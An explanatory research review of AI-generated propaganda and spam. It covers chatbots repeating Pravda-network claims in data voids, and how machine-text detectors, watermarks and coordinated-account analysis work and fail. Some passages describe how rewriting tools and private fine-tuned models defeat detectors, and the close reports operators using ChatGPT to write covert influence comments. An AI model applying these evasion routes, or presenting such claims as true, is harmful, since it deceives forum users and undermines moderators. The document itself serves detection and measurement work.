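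The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the false claims, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article published that morning, so the test doesn't show that the stories had entered the models' training data.

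Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, from Manchester and Bern. Five percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In a passage quoted by Pulse Z, the researchers say most of those references were there to debunk the claims. One of the questions they took from NewsGuard, about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, led to no references to the Kremlin-linked network.

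The references that did appear were concentrated in subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered, which researchers call data voids. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots use dubious sites there because they can find little else, even if nobody has manipulated them. But data voids and manipulation can both be involved, because an operator who invents a story creates a subject that no reputable outlet has covered, and can then publish the only pages about it.

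Two tests from 2026 found higher rates than Alyukov and colleagues did. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 percent refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

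The second test, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), deliberately used questions about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested or false claims in about 70 percent of 128 answers. But that figure includes answers that attributed a claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 percent of all its answers), and Mistral in 48 percent (about 34 percent of all its answers).

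| Test | What researchers asked about | Chatbots or models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 | About 33% of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | 4 | 5% repeated disinformation |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one propaganda organisation | 5 | About 17% supported them |
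| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in data voids | 2 | 20% and 34% presented them as true |

These rates depend so much on the choice of questions that they can't show whether chatbots became more or less vulnerable between 2025 and 2026. Answers to the same question can also vary. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Some answers said yes, while others said there was no evidence.

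None of the tests measured how often people ask such questions. The share of all answers that repeat the propaganda as true is *v × r*, where *v* is the share of users' questions that fall into a data void the propagandists have filled, and *r* is the share of answers to those questions that present a false claim as true. If one question in 10,000 falls into such a void and *r* is 34 percent, Mistral's rate, about one answer in 29,000 would repeat the propaganda. That would be a poor way to reach the general public, but it could matter to people looking up a particular village, official or accusation.

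GDI also tested blocking 191 sites from Claude as a possible remedy. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but blocking the original sites may do little once other sites have repeated their claims. Lawfare describes this happening with Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose invented stories spread through fringe outlets until they reached search results. Wikipedia articles have also cited sites in the Pravda network, according to EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation. An AI company can't block Wikipedia without losing a great deal of accurate information.

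## Detecting machine-written posts and coordinated accounts

A moderator who suspects that a language model wrote a post can examine the text, or investigate the account that posted it and what other accounts are doing. Examining the text works well for long essays but badly for typical forum comments. Investigating accounts takes more effort, but an operator can't evade it just by writing better posts.

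### How text detectors work

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Because models build text from likely continuations, their writing tends to be more predictable than that of people, who more often choose unexpected words.

Predictability alone can mislead, because a model that someone asks about an unusual subject also produces unusual words. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two widely used statistical detectors, correct for this in different ways. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, give the formulas. For each token, Fast-DetectGPT takes the logarithm of its probability, ℓ, and subtracts μ, the average value a model would expect at that point. It adds up the differences and divides by the square root of the summed variances, v:

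score = Σ(ℓ − μ) / √(Σv)

Binoculars detects machine-written text using two related language models. It measures how surprising the text is to the first model, then divides that by how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, because the text is hardly more surprising than the second model's predictions.

Classifiers such as the commercial detector Pangram learn to distinguish machine writing from human writing by training on many examples of each. In data from Pangram (2025), for instance, the word "delve" appeared nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing, though the classifier also uses the words around it.

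A classifier can miss text from a model unlike those in its training data. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after GPT-5.4's release, the classifier Pangram judged 66 percent of the scientific abstracts the model wrote to be fully human. Pangram did much better after an update in May 2026.

The best detectors are now very accurate on long passages of ordinary prose. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Of 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught almost all the passages that models wrote from a simple instruction, but they missed 10 to 18 percent of those in which a model imitated a particular author.

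Pangram says its newest major version, Pangram 4, catches more than 99 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 0.004 percent of human ones. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) found in *SnapJudge* that it caught only 32 percent of mathematical proofs written by leading models when given text extracted from PDFs. A detector's error rates therefore apply only to the kind of writing it was tested on.

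Deliberate rewriting can also defeat detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that fewer than 4 percent of machine-written abstracts remained detectable after software rewrote them to seem more human. According to The Decoder, Pangram reports that the latest version of its detector, tested on different material, catches 98.83 percent of texts from 13 rewriting tools.

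### Why short posts are hard

One or two odd words can change a short text's average predictability a great deal. These fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the text's length. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when someone sets a detector's threshold on long texts and applies it to short ones. If the average score of human writing stays the same at every length, the false positive rate for texts of *n* tokens is:

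1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, z is how many standard deviations the threshold is above the human average at that length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of 200-token human texts has a z of 2.33. At 50 tokens the square root is one half, so the threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average and wrongly flags about 12 percent of human texts.

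Janga and Zhan then tested Binoculars on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, using machine text from two small open-weight models. The middle column below shows the false positive rate at each text length with a single threshold, set to give a rate of 5 percent at 200 tokens. The right column shows the share of machine text Binoculars detected when each length had its own threshold, also set for a 5 percent false positive rate.

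| Length in tokens | False positives with one threshold | Machine text caught with a threshold for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11% |
| 20 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% |
| 200 | 7% | 59% |

The posts in Musser's cost model are 40 tokens long. At that length, Binoculars would miss around four in five.

Researchers often deal with this problem by discarding short texts. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected about 38 million Reddit comments but analysed only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens. They counted a comment as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT put the probability at 99 percent or more. Both rules reduce false positives, but the length rule excludes most comments, including any as short as the ten-word ones that High Five posted in the Philippines. Pangram requires at least 50 words, and Wu, Ng and colleagues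 (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, excluded LinkedIn posts shorter than that.

Zhou and Zhan tested detectors on 12,000 short posts about disasters, half of them written by a small model. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen machine-written post a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Fourteen combinations of detector and language model scored between 40 and 52 percent. With thresholds meant to keep false positives low, the best combination caught 3.6 percent of the machine-written posts. A classifier built for social media flagged 39 percent of the machine-written posts and 38 percent of the human ones.

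Retraining that classifier on disaster posts raised its score to 82 percent, but the retrained version seems to have relied largely on superficial differences. A simple program that used only seven features, such as length, hashtags and dashes, scored 78 percent at distinguishing the original human posts from factual machine-written ones. An operator's posts might not have the same features.

Other classifiers do better on short posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained classifiers on the results. The best scored 97 percent on new posts from the same collection and 92 percent on posts of up to 50 characters. But none of the classifiers scored above 72 percent on posts by real Twitter bots. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a study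 of commercial detectors, found that Pangram made almost no errors even on passages of 50 words or fewer.

These results suggest that classifiers can sometimes detect short machine-written text, but that they need training on similar material. Operators can withhold that material by using a private model. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 social media posts and found that detectors were much less effective on posts from a fine-tuned model that the detectors' makers couldn't access.

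### How many flags are correct

Suppose that 2 percent of a forum's posts are machine-written, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Of 10,000 posts, 200 are machine-written and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 human posts. About 65 percent of the flagged posts, 180 out of 278, are really machine-written. In general:

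share of flags that are correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

If only 0.2 percent of posts were machine-written, 15 percent of the flags would be correct, compared with 91 percent if 10 percent of posts were machine-written. In the table, prevalence stays at 2 percent and the detector varies.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags that are correct |
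|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| The same, with more false positives | 90% | 4.5% | 29% |
| Binoculars on 50-token texts | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| Pangram 4, by the company's figures | 99% | 0.004% | 99.8% |

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the second row's 4.5 percent rate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They set an open-weight classifier from Pangram to a 1 percent false positive rate on test data, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing machine-written text. It flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, which supports the company's claim that false positives are rare, at least on web pages.

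Even a 1 percent false-positive rate causes trouble on a large site. Reddit's users write about 12 million posts and comments a day. If humans write 98 percent of them, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 117,000 a day, nearly as many as Reddit's volunteer moderators now remove by hand.

### Second-language writers and people who edit with AI

False positives don't affect everyone equally. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers. In one subset, a simple measure of predictability flagged every text, while Binoculars flagged 0.1 percent. Unfairness to these writers depends heavily on the choice of detector and threshold. But a detector that rarely flags human writers may also miss most machine-written text. Huang and colleagues found that, with false positives limited to 0.1 percent, Binoculars caught only about 0.1 percent of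 scientific prose by leading models when the text was extracted from PDFs.

People who ask a model to correct their own writing face a greater risk of being flagged. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43 percent of human texts after a model had made extremely minor edits, and GPTZero flagged 65 percent. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. A model did edit these texts, so a flag isn't always wrong about AI use, but a moderator who takes it as evidence of spam is mistaken.

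Some detectors also label texts as "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays written before ChatGPT as simply "AI". False positives became much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI use. A forum that wants to protect people who use AI for editing should therefore not punish anyone for a "mixed" result alone.

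A rule against machine-written text could also affect people in some countries more than others. Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores among LinkedIn authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain. Authors in the first three countries may use AI more, perhaps to write in a second language, or the detector may more often mistake their own writing for AI text. Either way, a platform that hid posts with high scores would disadvantage them.

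### Whether people can tell

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to spot machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly identified machine-written self-descriptions 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish news articles by six models from human-written ones, even when the model was small enough to run on a laptop.

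Readers tend to attribute informal language and mentions of family life to human writers, according to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, but a model can easily produce both. Longer contact doesn't necessarily help people spot bots. In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people discussed politics with bots and one another on a private social network for four days at a time. They were wrong about which accounts were bots 58 percent of the time.

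Practice seems to help people recognise machine-written text more than instruction does. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), frequent users of language models judged whether 300 articles were machine-written. The majority vote of five of them was almost always right, and they noticed tone and lack of originality as well as words that models overuse. Experienced moderators may develop the same skill, but a ten-word comment gives them far less to judge than an article.

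### fox8 and the value of an account's history

In 2023 the researchers Yang and Menczer discovered fox8, a network of Twitter bots, because its accounts had posted a language model's refusal messages. Searching for such messages finds only operators who don't check their output, since the messages are easy to filter out.

The bots they found remain useful for testing detectors, and Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifiers struggled with Twitter posts from these bots. When the researchers averaged the scores of each account's posts, their best classifier's result rose from 72 to 99 percent. Twenty posts per account were enough to reach about 97 percent. Averaging the scores of many short posts reduces random errors, as reading one long text does.

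This makes long-lived personas easier to detect, because every post adds evidence. It could also make commercial spam unprofitable. In the earlier example, a ten-cent account had to last for 25 posts to pay for itself, so a spammer would lose money if the platform reliably removed such accounts after 20. Accounts that post only once or twice would escape. Averaging also doesn't correct consistent errors, so if a detector mistakes someone's natural style for a machine's, more posts make the false result look more certain. The fox8 bots were unusually careless and used early models, so current bots may be harder to catch.

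### Clues that varied wording leaves behind

A language model removes the copypasta clue by wording every post differently. It doesn't change where the accounts came from or what their operator wants them to achieve, so several other clues can remain:

- Timing: accounts post within minutes of one another, or all stop at the end of the same working day.
- Shared links: the accounts promote the same little-known websites or use the same affiliate link.
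- Creation dates: many of the accounts opened within a few days of one another, perhaps because a vendor registered them in bulk.
- Network structure: the accounts mostly follow, like and answer one another.

To find coordinated accounts, researchers list what each account shared and when, calculate how similar every pair of accounts is, and connect the pairs that are more similar than chance would explain. Suppose a forum's users share 10,000 different links and two accounts each pick ten at random. On average, they would have 10 × 10 / 10,000, or 0.01, links in common. If they have five in common, the accounts are probably connected. In practice, people don't choose links at random, so sharing an obscure link is better evidence than sharing the day's main news story.

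Coordination can be innocent. Fans of a band may all post the same video within an hour, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and viral trends can also produce aligned activity. Investigators therefore usually need more than one clue to identify deceptive coordination.

Operators can adapt too. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts adjust the intervals between their posts and imitate the language of genuine communities. It suggests looking for changes in an account's own behaviour, which could help expose accounts that operators have bought, as they probably did with the "Kenya Watchtower" page. *Beyond Content* (2026) also identifies influence operation accounts by their behaviour rather than their text.

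Some systems use both an account's text and its behaviour to detect bots. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) achieved up to 98.46 percent accuracy in finding bots run by language models. If that accuracy held for both people and bots, and 2 percent of accounts were bots, only 57 percent of flagged accounts would be bots, so a platform would still need someone to check them.

Researchers seldom know for certain which real accounts a model runs, so some build simulations in which they do. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates discussion on Telegram during a crisis to test methods for finding coordinated channels. It cites BotSim, an earlier simulation of a Twitter-like platform, on which detectors trained on older bots became less accurate. *Optimal and heuristic strategies* gives some evidence that AI agents acting without direct human control coordinate in patterns like those of real campaigns. If so, the swarms that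 Schroeder and colleagues describe might still be detectable from their behaviour.

Many operators still use copypasta. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) found coordinated Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X by searching for identical text that several accounts had posted and at least one had posted more than once. Searching for copied text is still worthwhile, but it is increasingly biased towards finding careless operators, so exposed campaigns may be cruder than campaigns in general.

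### Watermarks and labels

AI companies could make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their models' output. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into a "green" half and the rest at each step, and the software makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Someone with the key can then count the green tokens, *g*, among a text's *n* tokens and calculate:

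z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

About half the tokens in human text should be green. If 70 percent of the tokens in a 200-token text are green, the z-score is 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million human texts. In a 40-token comment with the same share, the z-score is only 2.5, and about 0.8 percent of human comments of that length would have at least as many green tokens. Watermarks therefore also work poorly on short posts, as Janga and Zhan point out.

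Editing can weaken a watermark, and the company that runs the model has to add it. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately can leave it out. The Chinese law enforcement user described using such models in reports that OpenAI obtained. Watermarks are therefore more likely to identify ordinary users, and operators who choose commercial models for convenience, than determined propagandists.

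The EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI both require companies to put conspicuous and machine-readable markers on AI output, according to an April 2026 review by Gao and colleagues. They found that only China had national rules strictly requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated material in any public online space. Other laws on distributing such material were rare, except for those on harmful deepfakes, so platforms mostly set their own rules.

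Requiring labels on AI-generated content is unlikely to stop covert operators, who already hide their identities, but it gives platforms and regulators another reason to act against them. Labels may also have little effect on persuasion. PsyPost describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues put different authorship labels on messages about four public policies, and labelling the messages as AI-generated didn't stop people from believing them. Labels could still reduce a post's reach. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that labels lowered engagement on TikTok.

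### Moderating with language models

Moderators can also use general-purpose models to look for machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models rarely flagged documents written entirely by people as AI writing, and more capable models were generally better at detection. Smaller, older models can do worse than chance. In Zhou and Zhan's test on posts about disasters, one version of Llama 3 flagged 19 percent of human posts and only 13 percent of machine-written ones.

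Checking whether a comment is machine-written costs more than generating one. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4 costs 5 cents per 100 words, so checking a 50-word comment costs about 2.5 cents. Writing a short comment with DeepSeek costs about 0.03 cents, roughly one eightieth as much. At Pangram's price, checking 12 million 50-word comments would cost a platform about $300,000, and it would have to pay that every day if it received that many daily. A large platform therefore has reason to build its own detector or check only some posts.

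*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a platform that used a model to check every post with more than 500 views, which came to millions a day. The platform identified creators who posted an excessive amount of AI-generated material, exempted those with high engagement, and showed the others' posts less often to new and infrequent users. After six weeks, infrequent users viewed 0.21 percent more posts, a small gain that measures use of the platform rather than the detector's accuracy.

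Judging creators by many posts reduces random errors, and mistakenly showing someone's posts less often does less harm than mistakenly banning them. But a 500-view minimum would miss campaigns spread over thousands of comments that each get few views. Creators may also never learn that the platform has demoted them, which makes errors hard to challenge.

Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against automatic bans and want a person to review any punishment. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should not classify texts of a given length if it catches too few of the machine-written ones at that length. When they required it to catch at least 30 percent, none of the three detectors they tested classified texts of 100 tokens or fewer. For most forum comments, such a detector would report that the text was too short to judge.

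## How much machine-written text there is on forums and the web

Researchers have run detectors over millions of forum posts and web pages to estimate how many a language model wrote or edited. Their estimates range from about 2 percent of Reddit replies to about a quarter of web pages and 41 percent of long LinkedIn posts. Some of this variation is because they used different detectors and minimum text lengths. None of them checked whether the texts were spam or propaganda.

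### From flagged texts to prevalence

The share of texts a detector flags isn't the share that are machine-written, because the detector flags some human texts and misses some machine-written ones. If P is the prevalence, S the sensitivity and F the false positive rate, then:

flagged share = P × S + (1 − P) × F

Solving for P gives:

P = (flagged share − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of machine-written posts but also flags 2 percent of human-written ones. If it flags 3 percent of a forum's posts, then the share that is machine-written is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3 percent, and about two thirds of the flags are wrong. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

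The estimate depends heavily on F when machine-written text is rare. In the example, a false positive rate of 1 percent would give a prevalence of 2.5 percent, and a rate of 3 percent would give zero. When machine-written text is common, the estimate depends more on S. If the detector flags 30 percent of posts, raising F from 2 to 3 percent lowers the estimate only from 36 to 35 percent, while lowering S from 80 to 60 percent instead raises it to 48 percent.

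Researchers can measure F on texts from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people wrote. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) did this in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, using a method that estimates AI use from the adjectives in a set of papers. The method attributed 13.1 percent of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022 to language models. After correcting for this, they estimated the share for 2023 to 2025 at 21.4 percent, which implies an uncorrected figure of about 32 percent.

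Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers rarely know which real posts a model wrote. They have to rely on test collections, which can be too easy. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open-weight detector caught 90 percent of machine-written English texts, but only 73 percent when they left out a collection related to the detector's training data. Using the higher figure would have made their prevalence estimate about a fifth too low.

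### Reddit from 2022 to 2024

La Cava and colleagues measured machine-written text in 51 large Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. The overall share was low under the strict length and probability rules described earlier, but it was much higher in some communities in particular months.

| Type of community | Highest monthly share of comments | Community | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
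| Identity | 8.46% | r/teenagers | February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.69% | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.33% | r/askscience | July 2023 |
| Casual chat | 3.13% | r/funny | May 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.28% | r/politics | September 2023 |

The discussion communities, where a propagandist would have most reason to post, had the lowest peak, but this is only weak evidence that propagandists weren't there. The group included r/changemyview, where the Zurich researchers were secretly posting AI-written comments during the last two months of the study, yet the group's monthly share never exceeded 1.28 percent. Either the detector missed many of the team's comments or they made up too little of the discussion to raise the share noticeably.

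At the peak, about 2 percent of users posted comments that the detector flagged. It usually flagged only 10 to 40 percent of those users' comments, which suggests they were people who sometimes used a model rather than fully automated accounts. But an automated account would look the same if the detector missed most of its comments. The study also left out users with a single post, which would exclude some disposable spam accounts.

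Machine-written comments mostly received about as many votes as human ones. La Cava and colleagues compared them in 102 combinations of community and month and found a consistent difference in 26. The machine-written comments received more votes in 25 of those. Results for the posts that start discussions were mixed. The comparison didn't control for the topic or the author's popularity, so it can't show that using a model attracts more votes.

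The study is more useful for comparing communities than for estimating how much machine-written text Reddit contained. The researchers didn't correct for the detector's errors, and lowering its threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubled their estimate. The detector also flagged some r/teenagers comments from before ChatGPT existed. The researchers attributed these repetitive, unpunctuated comments to cruder software, but some may have been false positives.

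### Later counts on Reddit, X and other platforms

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used Reddit data up to November 2025 to test whether machine-written posts had hidden a fall in the number of people asking for advice. They compared how average detector scores changed in advice and hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25, rather than counting flagged posts, so any bias that stays the same over time cancels out.

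Scores for posts in advice communities rose by 0.053 relative to those in hobby communities. Test posts by four language models scored 1.56 to 2.48 higher than human posts, so this rise corresponds to an extra 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points of machine-written posts. Comments showed no such rise. These figures measure only the difference between the two kinds of community, so they exclude any increase common to both.

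Fast-DetectGPT, the detector La Cava and colleagues had used, did poorly on comments by newer models. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, it rated GPT-4o's comments as more likely to be machine-written than human ones 79 percent of the time, but the figure for the three other models was only 55 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. The earlier study's results may have been less affected, because its comments were longer and most predated those models. The same study repeated today could miss much of the machine-written text.

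Pangram has more recent figures from its browser extension, which checks posts as people scroll past them. Users who agreed to share their data supplied about a million posts of at least 50 words between April and June 2026. The table gives the percentages of these posts that Pangram classified as fully machine-written, as reported by The Decoder.

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
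|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Replies made up 72 percent of the Reddit sample, and Pangram classified 98.1 percent of them as human. According to PPC Land, 11.6 percent of the posts that start discussions were machine-written. The gap remained when Pangram compared posts of similar length. This difference matters for hidden advertising because a planted question about skincare routines starts a discussion, while the planted recommendations are replies.

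The extension measures what people see, unlike a count of everything online, but its users aren't typical. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI writing. The figures could instead be too high if people install it because their feeds are full of such writing. Pangram also sells the detector, so it benefits from attention to the problem.

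Pangram's count did not include Quora, but *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025) covered about 2.4 million posts from Quora, Medium and Reddit. La Cava and colleagues cite its estimates that roughly 40 percent of news contributions on Medium and Quora were machine-written, and about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts, between January 2022 and July 2024. The Quora figure is too old to describe the site in late 2026.

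### A quarter of web pages

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two detectors and estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page. They estimated that about 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 archive contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

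The estimate was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. The second figure is less certain because the main detector caught only 36 percent of the non-English machine-written texts in a test collection, and correcting for this nearly triples the number of pages counted as machine-written. If the detector catches a larger share on real pages, which the researchers consider possible, 17 percent is too high.

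They also sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. Prevalence was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent on the most connected. The two least connected groups contained about 70 percent of pages and accounted for 79 percent of the increase since December 2021. Sites in these groups included those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. People probably spend more time on well-connected sites, so they may encounter machine-written text less often than the overall figure suggests.

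The 24 percent figure doesn't apply to forums. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or sites that block it, which excludes many of the largest social platforms. The study also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and scored a page of comments as a single document.

### Why Pew's figure is lower

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. The overall share is lower because old pages can stay online for years. However, the 35 percent figure relies on publication dates, which only 10 to 15 percent of pages carried, and Pew notes that those pages aren't a random subset.

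Both studies sampled Common Crawl and used the same Pangram model, so the gap is surprising. It is even wider for English pages, at 10 percent against 33. Pew reported the flagged share without correcting it. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, roughly what the detector flagged before ChatGPT, and a sensitivity of 73 percent, the formula gives:

(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.73 − 0.01) = 12.5 percent

Correcting Pew's figure in this way barely narrows the gap. The corrected figure would reach 33 percent only if the detector had missed more than 70 percent of the machine-written pages in Pew's sample. It may have missed more there than in the other study, because Pew seems to have used a stricter threshold. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5 percent of English pages from before 2022. They also extracted each page's main text and discarded short pages, while Pew scored all the body text,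 which can include menus. These differences may explain the gap, but neither study tested that.

Both studies show that the share is rising quickly. Pew also found that em dashes, which models use heavily, appeared about twice as often in 2026 as in 2023 on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. These counts don't depend on a detector, but some of the increase may come from people picking up habits from the machine-written text they read.

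### Machine-written text and deceptive text

A detector estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text, not whether the text is deceptive. A model can write an honest web page for a dog-walking service. People wrote Cyber Front Z's deceptive comments, and the research papers that the Burke Institute copied would also count as human writing. 404 Media's headline on the Pangram figures was *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, but the extension didn't check whether a post was spam.

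LinkedIn posts give some idea of what people use models for. Wu and colleagues ranked authors by how machine-like their posts were and compared the top and bottom fifths. The heaviest AI users put links in 12.3 percent of their posts, compared with 33.2 percent for the lightest users. They wrote more about jobs and employment and less about politics, which appeared in 1.6 percent of their posts, compared with 5.9 percent. Mass posting of affiliate links or political propaganda would have produced the opposite pattern. The heaviest users more often asked readers to share, comment or follow, but that is ordinary self-promotion on LinkedIn. The pattern may be different on anonymous forums, and hidden advertisements don't always contain links.

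Some machine-written pages are certainly spam. PPC Land mentions a network of more than 200 websites that used language models to produce clickbait for as little as $2.25 an article. Visokay and colleagues didn't sort pages by purpose, so they can't say how many of the least connected sites are small businesses rather than content farms. Nobody has counted who posts AI-assisted text, but ordinary people and firms probably post most of it, given the LinkedIn results and the kinds of site where it has grown fastest.

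Covert operations are also too small to show up in these estimates. The thousand personas in the earlier swarm example would produce 10,000 posts a day, or 0.08 percent of the about 12 million posts and comments that Reddit users write daily. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in a detector's false positive rate would hide the whole operation. The share of machine-written text could double because honest users adopted AI, and a large propaganda campaign could begin or end without visibly changing it.

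Cloudflare found that bots made 61.9 percent of search requests in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). This figure counts automated visits rather than machine-written text, since a bot can read a forum without posting there.

### What data would measure spam and propaganda

Measuring deceptive machine-written text requires evidence about accounts as well as texts, and platforms hold most of that evidence. A platform could draw a random sample of posts and have investigators judge from registration records, shared links and coordination whether each account was deceptive. A detector could separately score how likely each post was to be machine-written. If 0.5 percent of posts came from deceptive accounts and a model wrote 60 percent of those, deceptive machine-written posts would make up 0.3 percent of the total. A sample of 10,000 posts would then contain only about 30 of them, so the investigators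 would need a large sample.

Platforms could start by measuring how much of the spam they have already removed was machine-written. Reddit, which caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, could run a detector on removed posts from before and after ChatGPT's release. This would show how far the spammers Reddit catches have switched to language models, but not how much spam it misses.

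Two independent searches of the same posts could give a rough estimate of how much spam goes undetected. Suppose a platform's software finds 1,000 spam posts and moderators, working separately, find 500, including 200 that the software also found. The software caught 40 percent of the spam the moderators found, so the total is probably around 1,000 / 0.4, or 2,500. If both tend to find the same obvious spam, the true total is higher.

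Researchers also need to know how many people see these posts. Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector* is collecting data on AI-generated posts in volunteers' X and LinkedIn feeds and on how people engage with them. Combining such data with platforms' account records would show how often people see machine-written posts that are deceptive.

To find out whether cheap machine-written text has increased spam, researchers would need monthly spam counts that begin before ChatGPT's release and use the same definition of spam throughout. They would also need to know how the platform's filters had changed, since better filters catch more spam even if spammers post no more than before.

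## What refusals and bans by AI companies cost an operator

If an operator uses a hosted model, which runs on the AI company's computers, the company can act when the operator asks for the text, whereas a forum can act only once a post has appeared. An operator who finds the company's controls too troublesome can go back to writing by hand or download an open-weight model.

### Refusals, monitoring, bans and regional blocks

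Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. In Musser's cost model, refusals lower the usable rate, because a refused request produces nothing to post. But a model can refuse only requests it classifies as harmful, and covert campaigns mostly need ordinary-looking text. According to OpenAI, the operators of Data Center Bandwagon got ChatGPT to write comments about electricity prices, although it refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

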